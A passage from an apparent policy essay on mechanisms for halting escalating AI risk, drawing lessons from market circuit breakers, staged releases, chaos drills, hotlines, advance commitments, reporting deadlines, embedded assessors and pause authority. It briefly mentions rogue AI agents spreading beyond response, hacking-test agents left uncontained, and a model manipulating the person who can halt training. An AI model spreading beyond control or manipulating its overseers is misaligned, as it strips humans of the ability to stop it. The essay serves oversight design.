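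Traders knew where the limits were, so anyone who expected a halt had a reason to sell while they still could, and their selling pushed the index towards the limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a limit. They did not find this pattern in a comparison period without the rule, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered it. However, steadier measures, such as ordinary volatility, did not change near the limit, and the rule was in force for only four days.

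Researchers disagree about whether the American rule has the same flaw. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. One difference may be that after a first halt, the American market could fall another 6 percentage points before the next limit, while the Chinese market could fall only 2.

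A known trigger for pulling back can change how people behave as they get near it. An AI company approaching a capability threshold might rush to train its next model before the restrictions apply, or test less often to avoid finding out that it has crossed the threshold. Keeping the trigger secret would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the company had complied.

Setting a trigger at the right level also takes practice. The first halts in American stock trading, in October 1997, began after a fall of about 4.5 percent. Regulators judged that too small to justify stopping, and the exchanges raised the first limit to 10 percent. In May 2010 the market fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the limit to 7 percent. The limit has to be tight enough to stop a crash without stopping people who have good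 reasons to trade. AI developers have had far less time to find the right level for their own triggers.

### Keeping the first harm small

A *staged release*, which gives a change to a small share of users first, produces a warning sign while the harm is still small. This makes escalation easier to notice and delays the point of no return.

Staged release, in which a company releases a product to a small share of users first, is good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones, including very serious ones. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000. Releasing the product to 500 million people at once would harm 50,000 of them. Releasing it to 1 percent of them first would harm 500, which is still enough for the company to notice. But if the fault harms one user in ten million, there is a 61 percent chance that it would harm nobody in the first group, and the company would go ahead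 with the full release.

Microsoft has published unusually good evidence for stopping faulty updates automatically. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that monitors updates as they spread through Microsoft's cloud and stops those that seem to cause faults. Over 18 months, no bad update of the kind that directly affects customers' machines caused a major outage in the company's main computing service. About one in 13 of the program's alarms for these updates was false, so engineers sometimes held back a harmless update.

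The main drawback of staging is that it delays updates, including urgent security fixes, which is one reason companies exempt some updates from it. Staging also depends on being able to stop the spread, so it offers little protection once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Breaking things on purpose

Using a recovery plan is the surest way to find out whether it works. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Netflix later began simulating the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. In September 2015, a real failure disrupted many services in one of those regions for hours. Netflix reported only a brief interruption and credited the exercises.

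This kind of rehearsal mainly strengthens the fourth step, making the action work. Even preparing for a rehearsal can expose mistakes. In 2019, American exchanges planned their first test of how to reopen the day after a 20 percent market fall. According to the MWCB Working Group, they discovered that their plans for the next morning differed and that one data system would have rejected closing prices during the trading halt that follows such a fall. They fixed both problems without going through a real crash.

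Rehearsals can also cause the accident they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut. In 1979, training data caused American warning screens to show a false missile attack.

Exercises for AI emergencies have so far mostly been discussions. RAND ran one scenario four times, with players acting as the president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that if an AI agent was responsible, it might already have spread too far by the time they met for any response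 to be effective.

In another RAND exercise, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers while criminals used an AI model for cyberattacks, a case of misuse rather than lost control. Without agreed triggers for declaring a crisis, the officials spent their time debating what they were facing.

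AI companies practise too, though little about it is public. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its teams work through a range of scenarios. But the planning it describes, by executives at several companies, is mainly about the political reaction to a disaster and how to educate members of Congress, which may be useful to the companies but doesn't help anyone shut down an agent.

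*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to run drills covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) It also recommends building ways to block agents quickly, setting up a channel for reports from outside victims, and verifying containment before restarting. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 without having contained the agents. The guidance is voluntary, and drills take time from people who would otherwise be watching real systems.

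### Lines of communication

The clearest measured gain in speed comes from CRITIC, an American alert network set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The State Department still drills its staff to deliver such messages in under ten minutes. A fast channel can be misused or flooded with alarms, so one agency controlled which messages went out.

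The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to end. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. It mainly strengthens the second step, because a government can use it to explain an action that would otherwise look like an attack.

The best-documented use of the Washington-Moscow hotline came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet governments exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that American aircraft were flying there to investigate, so that nobody would mistake them for an intervention. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped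 fighting, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. The war ended that day, but it is impossible to tell from the record how much the messages contributed.

The American and Soviet governments also used their hotline in later crises, including the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, though much less is known about what difference it made. A hotline is cheap to run, but it works only if the other side answers and the two sides believe each other. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the war game Proud Prophet, the two sides talked over a hotline, but neither believed the other.

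### Promises made in advance

Someone who commits to stopping before a crisis is trying to strengthen the third step. Whether this works depends on who can cancel the commitment and the consequences of breaking it.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who did not, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. Putting money at stake in advance seems to help, but few people volunteer to do it.

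Governments have a weaker record of keeping to limits they set in advance. European Union countries agreed in the 1990s to keep budget deficits below 3 percent of national output or face penalties, a rule that Germany had pushed hard for. When France and Germany broke it in 2003, the other finance ministers, who had to enforce the rule, voted to suspend the proceedings against them, knowing they might need the same leniency later.

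AI companies have kept some promises and not others. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept pledges made from 2023 onwards. The companies averaged about half the possible points overall, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights. Some of the missing points may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to publish their security measures. But secrecy does not explain Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, which the company could rewrite on its own, much as traders could move their own loss limits.

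A promise that nobody can cancel is risky, because circumstances may change or the rule may have been wrong. Commitment devices can also prevent people from pulling back. In 1914, General Yanushkevich planned to smash his telephone so that the Tsar could not change course.

### Duties to report, and outsiders in the building

Reporting duties strengthen the second step by letting someone outside the company connect signs that its own staff have missed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now sets reporting deadlines for AI developers, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

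| Rules | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
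| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement. In July 2026 OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face one day after making the connection, sooner than all of these limits would require except the 24-hour one. The deadlines would not have shortened the seven weeks before that, which were the problem. They could even discourage a company from investigating closely, and writing reports takes up responders' time during an emergency. The American guidance also covers near misses, which would catch problems sooner, but it is voluntary.

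Outside assessors can notice a problem before the company does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

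It is too early to know whether these arrangements catch problems in time, but banking offers some evidence. In 1983 an American regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and the office lost most of its supervisory staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the banks overseen by that office took more risks once examinations became less frequent. But examiners can miss problems even when they work on site. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of them on its premises in 2012, when its London traders lost about $6 billion. Assessors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

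The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, adds external auditing to these measures. The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates had not changed, but the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

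### Who may stop the work

Assessors can raise an alarm, but they can't stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a system that gives this power to several people. Her plan is for a single project, run by the US government, to build AI that matches human abilities across the board. The project would stop at four kinds of pause point:

- before the main training run begins;
- after it ends, before further training refines the model;
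- before staff use the model for their own work;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each stopping point, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of a civilian board of experts that continuing was safe. Congress would give the board its legal authority. If the threshold were two-thirds of a nine-member board, four doubtful members could keep the project stopped. These stops remove much of the burden from the first two steps, because they happen even if nobody has seen a warning sign.

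Dangers can also appear between pause points, so any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through one designated person. That person would avoid contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt.

No AI project has tried letting staff pause a training run, so the evidence comes from factories and other workplaces. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to report a fault. At many plants the cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. False alarms cause little disruption, so workers are more willing to pull the cord. Halting a training run could be much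 more expensive, and someone might pretend to see a danger in order to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would accept some of that risk but limit it by requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

She also thinks it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them. Long pauses would then be likely. A single national project would face no domestic competitors during a pause, but foreign competitors could continue.

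### Spending the extra safety

Any of these measures can fail by making people bolder. If a policy has a 2 percent chance of starting an escalation and people stop half of escalations in time, the risk of disaster is 1 percent. If a new safeguard raises their success rate to 90 percent, the risk falls to 0.2 percent. But if they respond by accepting a policy with a 10 percent chance of escalation, the risk returns to 1 percent.

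People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, but not always. In a German study from the 1980s and early 1990s, Munich taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove less carefully than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers took more risks. The difference may be that drivers can feel better brakes working and use them to go faster, but barely think about a seat belt.

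An AI company's leaders would certainly know about a new monitor or a tested shutdown, and could cite it when asking to give agents more access. Gamblers in the coin-toss experiments similarly became more willing to start betting when they had the option to quit later. A company can guard against this by keeping its old limits on what agents may do until the new safeguard has caught real problems, although this delays the commercial benefit.
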